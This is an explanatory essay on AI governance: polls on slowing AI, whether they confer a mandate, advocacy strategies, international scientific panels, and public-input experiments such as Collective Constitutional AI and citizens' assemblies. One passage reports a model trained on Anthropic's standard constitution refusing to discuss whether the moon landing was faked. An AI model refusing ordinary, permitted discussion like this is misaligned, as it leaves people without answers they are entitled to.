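When the Future of Life Institute (2025) published its poll, it wrote that the public's preference for strong oversight "signals a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to advance cautiously. The argument is roughly that people should have a say over decisions that put them at serious risk, that most of them want AI to slow down, and that a government that slows it therefore acts with their authority.

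It is doubtful that polls give governments a mandate to slow AI. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1990 that even winning the US presidency gives no mandate for particular policies, because a vote for a candidate doesn't show which of the candidate's policies the voter wanted. A poll can show what people think of a single policy, but the people answering it aren't casting votes.

A poll would come close to a mandate only if the opinions in it were stable, informed, important to the people who hold them and specific about what the government should do. It would also need a channel through which those opinions authorise action. AP-NORC's 64% meets some of these conditions much better than others.

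Public support for more AI regulation has been fairly stable. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 69% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI in April 2025, and 74% thought so in March 2026. Attitudes to AI in general are less stable. Gallup (2026) reports that they improved for two years and then cooled. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to keep shifting as people experience AI's effects, as they have with nuclear power, where opinion has been very sensitive to accidents and other prominent events. Steady totals can also hide changes in individuals' answers. In a 1964 essay, Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans over several years and found that many had changed their answers on policy questions almost at random.

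It is harder to judge whether the 64% are informed. In a June 2026 poll by Narrative Strategies (2026), 48% of registered voters said they had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, and another 36% said some. But people can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, and some people give pollsters opinions on things they know nothing about. In an experiment from around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third took a position on it. Still, ignorance doesn't seem to drive support for regulation, since people in the seven-country study who knew more about AI supported regulation more. Citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence before giving their views, are one way to find out what an informed public would think.

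How highly voters rate AI as an issue depends on how the pollster asks. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which nearly eight in ten voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that 81% thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a plan for AI regulation and jobs. But AI seldom comes first when people name their own concerns, according to Ipsos pollster Alec Tyson's comments to The Verge, as relayed by AI Directory. Politicians have reason to care more about the unprompted answers, because voters who call AI regulation urgent but vote on grocery prices put little pressure on them to regulate AI.

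The poll is weakest on specificity. Someone who thinks AI is developing "too fast" might support licensing, limits on computing power, liability for harm or an international treaty, and might strongly oppose some of the others. AP-NORC also asked about priorities. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as very important, so the answers don't show which goals they would give up.

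Polls also give nobody legal power. Californians can make state law by majority vote through ballot initiatives, under constitutional amendments passed in 1911, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis of a proposed AI initiative. The United States has no national equivalent, so voters have to rely on elections, and many trust neither party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

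### How the question changes the answer

In 1940, the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should forbid speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. Among those with an opinion, 54% of the first group would forbid the speeches and 75% of the second would not allow them, although both answers amount to the same policy.

Verasight's question on a pause began "Some experts have proposed", so respondents learned that some experts support the idea but not that others oppose it. The question also left out possible downsides, such as delayed medicines or China taking the lead in AI. A fairer version would give one argument on each side. Supporters might well still outnumber opponents, since the margin was very large (67% to 16%), but the exact figures deserve little weight.

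California had a striking case in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety precautions from developers of the largest AI models. The AI Policy Institute, which favours more regulation, found roughly 60% to 70% of Californians in support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll with 28% in support and 46% against. Few voters knew the bill well, so the pollster's description supplied most of what they knew about it. (Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.)

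Sponsors with an agenda can still run decent polls. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states and published results for each question, so critics can check the wording. More often, the problem is how people later describe the results. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, listed the Fox News result under the heading "Americans Are Demanding Stronger AI Regulation", but the voters had actually said they preferred a careful approach to a rapid one.

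The Fox question is still the best reply to the complaint that polls ignore China, because it mentioned the competition and about 80% chose caution anyway. President Trump cites the Chinese threat in opposing a slowdown, so this result is awkward for him. But the choice was between "careful" and "rapid" development, with no statement that caution would let China get ahead. Some voters may have assumed that the United States could be careful and stay in front. A harder question would be whether they wanted to slow down even if China did not.

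Combining policies also makes it harder to tell what people want. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, so support for the bill doesn't show how many people would accept each part. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both. Those views can be consistent, since a pause could come before slow development, but a legislator would have to decide which to enact first.

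### Does a government need a mandate?

An elected legislature already has the authority to pass a law slowing AI and doesn't need a poll to grant it. Elected governments often act on much weaker evidence of public support than polls on AI provide. Legislatures regulate food additives and radio frequencies without knowing what most voters think, and few people consider those laws illegitimate.

Polls don't give governments a mandate to speed up AI either. In an AP-NORC poll, 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, and 31% approved of Trump's handling of the issue. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* goes further, arguing that AI companies deploy extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. A defender of the companies would answer that people in a free society don't normally need the public's consent to do something legal. That is right about most products,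 but the presumption is weaker when an activity puts bystanders at risk, and the two sides disagree about whether AI does.

The polls therefore matter mainly as evidence of public opinion. They make it hard for a politician to claim that voters would not accept slower AI, and they show that people in both parties are concerned about AI. They are poor evidence about whether a particular pause would make anyone safer, and elected officials still have to choose between policies. Fox News reports that 63% of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023.

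### Should voters decide directly?

Some people conclude from the weakness of polls that voters should not decide AI policy directly. Edmund Burke made the classic case for this view in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his effort. His argument seems to fit AI well. The technology changes within months, so a good law needs frequent revision, but California's legislature usually can't amend a voter-approved law without the voters' approval.

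Campaign spending can also sway direct votes. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent more than $200 million supporting Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees. It passed with about 59% of the vote. A ballot measure on AI could attract similar spending from much richer companies.

Commentators have credited Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, with a version of this view. The headline of *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) claims that he admitted "no one" elected him and explained why that was acceptable. The article appeared in November 2026 and refers to the interviewer Anderson Cooper and the television programme *60 Minutes*. It probably draws on Cooper's interview with Amodei from November 2025, because *Anderson Cooper leaves CBS News’ ’60 Minutes’ after 20-year affiliation* (Bauder, 2026)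 reported Cooper's departure from the programme in February 2026.

CBS News' own account of that interview, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, suggests the opposite. In it, Amodei is "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions" being made by a few companies and a few people, and there is no argument that voters should stay out of them. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, likewise describes him as calling for more regulation and for leaving less of the decision to company leaders. By September 2026 he was telling the network "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). These statements don't commit him to a referendum, because someone can consistently oppose both company rule and direct votes, and want elected legislatures to decide.

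### Public campaigns or quiet policy work

People who work on AI safety disagree about what to do with these majorities. Holly Elmore, who founded the protest group PauseAI US, made an early case for campaigning in a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*. She thought the field had neglected public pressure because it was unfamiliar, and that an "outside game" of protest would complement the "inside game" of advising officials. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related argument to insiders in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He urged them to state their real beliefs about the danger "loudly and often", since in his experience frank warnings were better received than softened ones.

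Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, disagreed in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He argued that a mass movement would be hard to steer and would attract people with quite different grievances against technology. It could also damage safety specialists' reputation as expert advisers, and therefore their access to the officials who write the rules. An issue associated with one party tends to make little progress when the other is in power.

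Research on other movements offers some support to both sides. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared American districts where rain kept people away from the first big Tea Party rallies, in April 2009, with districts that stayed dry. The dry districts had larger rallies and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. This is unusually good evidence that protest works, because the weather was effectively random. But the Tea Party worked largely through one party, which is what Leicht's side fears.

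The effect on access may be smaller than insiders fear. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after disruptive protests by the climate group Just Stop Oil. Those who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. If AI protests have a similar effect, radical protesters could make the insiders look more reasonable. But the study measured public opinion, and officials may react differently.

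The most worrying evidence about quiet work comes from Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of rules on corporate takeovers in several countries. Culpepper found that business usually gets its way when voters are not paying attention, because legislators then rely on companies for expertise and risk little by ignoring everyone else. AI companies have far more money and technical staff than safety groups do, so a debate that stays quiet probably favours the companies.

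It is unclear whether campaigns have already polarised opinion on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points on the pace of AI development, but similar shares of each wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI. Trump's public opposition to a slowdown could explain the gap on pace as easily as anything campaigners have done. No study has yet compared the two strategies on AI, and a fair comparison would be difficult because the same legislators hear from both protesters and advisers.

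## Institutions that combine expert advice with public judgement

Some institutions try to use researchers' knowledge without letting them make the decision. Others try to find out what members of the public think once they have had time and information. How much either kind can achieve depends on who picks the participants, what the participants decide and whether anyone has to act on the result.

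### Scientific panels

The two main international panels on AI borrow a rule from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports aim to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". IPCC scientists can estimate how much a carbon tax would reduce emissions, but they can't recommend the tax, so their views inform the decision only as evidence.

The older of the two panels writes the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain backed the project, and the British government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition (January 2025), and 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers to comment on drafts. A second edition followed in February 2026. The writers control the text and make no policy recommendations. Governments don't have to respond to the report.

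The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out a more formal appointment process for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their annual report covers only non-military AI, so it leaves out much of what drives competition between the United States and China. They present it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has the power to regulate AI.

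Governments approve the IPCC's summaries of climate research line by line, but nobody at the United Nations has to approve the AI panel's findings. Line-by-line approval makes the IPCC's findings hard for governments to disown, but it also lets them remove what they dislike. In 2014, for example, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Without this approval step, the AI panel's members are freer, but governments have less reason to feel committed to the panel's findings.

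The United States objected to the panel's existence as well as its membership. United Nations records show that the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the US and Paraguay opposed. The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Inquirer reported that she also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel and refused to "cede authority" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The objection about authority is weak because the panel has none, but the complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN published its criteria, and the Secretary-General said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates, but criteria alone don't show why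 these 40 people were chosen over more than 2,500 others.

The limit on nationality may also reduce the panel's expertise. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. Four of the panel's 40 members come from these two countries. But the panel's job is to assess published research, which doesn't require having built a frontier model. Most countries lack the expertise to assess these models themselves, and they might not trust a panel drawn mainly from the two countries that make them.

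Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so a prominent believer in extinction risk helps to lead both. Someone who dismisses that risk, as Yann LeCun does, could reasonably object. But the panel's members elected him, and their mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus.

Experts who are barred from recommending policy can still bring values into a summary. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide whether to accept the hypothesis. The IPCC partly does this by reserving "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%. In its preliminary report, the UN panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities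 and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could mean a probability of 1% or 40%.

Probabilities would not settle which subjects to cover or how to describe them. For example, the same report defines good jobs as those with "fair compensation, worker autonomy and a reliable path to social dignity". Many people would accept that definition, but AI research could not show that it is right.

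Speed is probably the harder problem. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. In July 2026 it cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November, the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The panel's first comprehensive report isn't due until 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The short briefs it can publish between annual reports should help, but governments will still have to make some decisions before they have the evidence.

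### Collective Constitutional AI

Companies' experiments with public input mostly ask people for their values. The best documented is by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers against written principles, called a constitution, and developers use its choices to train the final model. Anthropic's staff had put together the standard constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of using one supplied by about a thousand Americans.

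A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region but not necessarily by race, which the company's tools didn't track. The team screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because trials without this screening had produced poor data. This excluded some people who may be affected by AI but haven't heard much about it.

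Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The team wrote the first 21 statements, and each person normally had to cast 30 votes before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything it considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. It deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That statement would be harder to dismiss today, because an AI agent with an email account can report things.

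To choose among the 275, software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. It then estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the shares together:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and just misses the cut-off. One with 98% and 50% scores 0.49 and falls well short, although it would win a simple majority vote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because the formula lets the smaller group block what the larger one wants, though it does not protect a minority spread thinly across both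 groups.

Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

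The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, so any consistent difference between them should come from the principles.

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |
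| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The two human ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time. That gap was barely statistically significant, and the gap for helpfulness was not significant. The paper's abstract describes the models as equivalent on both ratings, which is fair for practical purposes but omits the standard model's slight lead.

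The public model's answers to opinion questions also matched Americans' answers less closely, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because a model trained to be impartial more often declines to give an opinion. People evidently don't want a chatbot to copy their own views. The public model answered questions of fact more readily, and explained why scientists accept the moon landing when the standard model refused to discuss whether the landing was faked.

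The experiment did not measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated this for constitutional models. Participants could ask for principles such as honesty and kindness, but they had no say over what the model should do when two principles conflicted. The training process determined that.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic had no obligation to use the public constitution and mostly did not, but it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. In 2025, the company had an AI interviewer ask nearly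 81,000 Claude users about their uses of AI and their hopes for it. This exercise was far larger than the 2023 experiment, but it gave users no vote on the rules.

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to build prototypes for collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would allow. OpenAI doesn't appear to have traced any particular change in ChatGPT to one of the prototypes.

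Its later collective alignment work had a clearer effect. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious prompts. Staff compared the rankings with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched it. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes to the document, postponed others and rejected the rest. The effect on ChatGPT is harder to judge, because training doesn't always produce the behaviour the Model Spec describes.

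OpenAI asked participants to rank answers and Anthropic asked them to write principles, though both companies kept the final decision. Ranking four answers to an awkward question forced OpenAI's participants to make a trade-off, which Anthropic's participants could avoid. But Anthropic's participants could raise issues the company hadn't thought of, whereas OpenAI chose the questions.

Meta has held the largest online discussions. In 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Meta also held two smaller forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024. Yet Siu (2025), an associate director of the Stanford lab, cited Meta's internal AI guidelines in *Let the Public Govern AI* as an example of a few people making rules in private.

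### Alignment assemblies

In 2023, CIP began running public processes it calls alignment assemblies. Its partners have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Taiwan's government. The partner usually supplies the question and decides what to do with the answer.

CIP supports these institutions because it thinks better methods of public input could preserve progress, safety and participation, whereas people wrongly assume they must give up one of the three. Companies that race ahead sacrifice safety, while technocratic governance, which leaves policy largely to unelected specialists, sacrifices participation. Participation can also supply evidence because, as Huang and colleagues note, people harmed by a system are often well placed to recognise the harm. For example, a benefits claimant may notice before the designers do that an automated system misreads irregular wages.

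Taiwan is the best example of public input followed by a change in the law. In March 2024, its digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to recruit people for an online assembly on fraudulent content, including deepfake adverts. The 447 participants favoured making online platforms more responsible for the adverts they carry. In July, parliament passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers. The ministry may have wanted such a law anyway, so the assembly's influence is uncertain.

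Citizens' assemblies usually take longer and meet in person. In Ireland and France, members heard experts and deliberated for months. Ireland's assembly had 99 citizens, recruited by a polling company to mirror the population. In 2017 it recommended that parliament should be free to legalise abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate produced 149 proposals in 2020, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". France held no referendum on them, and Macron rejected or weakened many. Members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

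### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a global deliberation on what AI is for. AI companies would first consult hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots, then people would deliberate with each other online, and finally national assemblies would feed into a global one. In September, Landemore and Tang (2026) applied the idea to the speed of AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the leading AI companies and national governments.

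They argue that companies and countries are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above three-quarters. If someone both countries trust can convince each that the other is likely enough to slow down, neither has to be forced.

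Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems similar to that of employees. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators brought in by the companies, and using the companies' own danger thresholds, could reassure a rival government. They think the process needs a witness that all sides find credible.

The argument fails if the payoffs are different. If racing while the other country slowed down were worth 5, a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down, so a witness would not help. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might end in ruin for everyone, including the leader. A government that considers the danger small would disagree. The case for the assembly therefore depends partly on how large the danger is, a factual question on which AI researchers disagree.

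The assembly could be less credible to the countries it most needs to persuade because it represents all of humanity. If 100 seats were allocated by population, India would have about 18, China 17 and the United States four. A US government that rejected a UN panel with no powers would be unlikely to accept limits set by this assembly. It might also doubt that Chinese members could safely contradict their government. Giving the United States and China more seats would make the assembly more acceptable to them but less representative of everyone else.

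Landemore concedes that an unrepresentative sample would limit the legitimacy of the chatbot consultation in her August plan. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But that correction took decades, and she proposes using chatbots because there may not be time for anything slower. She also acknowledges that AI models used to summarise people's views could distort them, citing an investigation by *The Economist* which found that models' values are often more extreme than the average person's. Micah Weinberg of the Carnegie Endowment argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this sort of AI-assisted deliberation.

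Experts would have a lot of influence over any assembly, because most members would learn about frontier AI from whoever briefed them. A briefing that opened with extinction risk might produce different recommendations from one that opened with delayed cancer drugs, even if both were accurate. Organisers could let opposing sides choose their own witnesses, let members call additional ones, and publish all the material. They could also run two assemblies with separately written briefings. If both assemblies reached similar conclusions, those conclusions probably didn't depend on how either briefing was written.

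Enforcement looks like the biggest weakness. Members of the public can't tell from a data centre's records whether a company has kept its promise, so they would depend on the evaluators. They also couldn't punish a company that broke it. Landemore compares the global AI constitution in her August plan to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. She suggests that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. But the United States, one of the two countries that matter most, controls much of the computing power, so that threat would work poorly against it.

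Tang (2026) makes a stronger case for rules in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, arguing that voluntary promises let an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Tang compares AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which countries agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. That treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Governments wrote those restrictions, and an assembly would need governments to write similar ones.

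A citizens' assembly might do better with a narrower job than setting the pace of AI development. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that members could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Both tasks depend heavily on values, and neither requires the assembly to reconvene whenever a company releases a model.

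### Participation without power

Some scholars of AI ethics and participation think exercises like these can make matters worse. Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people about a system it has already decided to build and then presents the result as fair. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), also worry about companies co-opting participation for their own ends. On this view, affected communities need power over whether a system is built, as well as a say in how it behaves.

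*Power to the People?* gives Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, as one example. It collected more than 300 hours of Māori-language speech from volunteers and built its own speech recognition tools. It refused to hand the recordings to outside companies, which it could do because the community controlled the data.

Participants in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment could ask for a kinder chatbot but couldn't vote against training one, which fits many researchers' preference for involving the public downstream. The same criticism applies to governments. Essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warn, from experience in the United States and Singapore, that online consultation can engage people without giving them real influence unless institutions commit to doing so.

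The organisers accept parts of this. Huang and colleagues published their data, code and a list of their subjective decisions so that others could criticise them, and they argue that people may accept a result they dislike if the process was fair. Landemore wants governments to commit to acting on assemblies' results, and she wants the UN to guarantee that a process started by technology companies "does not end as one owned by them". Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants citizens' deliberation to be central to international AI governance, including the UN's Global Dialogue.

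Organisers can also point to the disability principle in Claude 3, a small change which shows that a public process can influence a model even without formal power. Companies could answer more of the criticism by promising in advance to explain publicly why they reject any recommendation. That would make participants harder to ignore, but a community that wanted to stop a system would still need a law, a vote or, like Te Hiku, control of something the developer needs.
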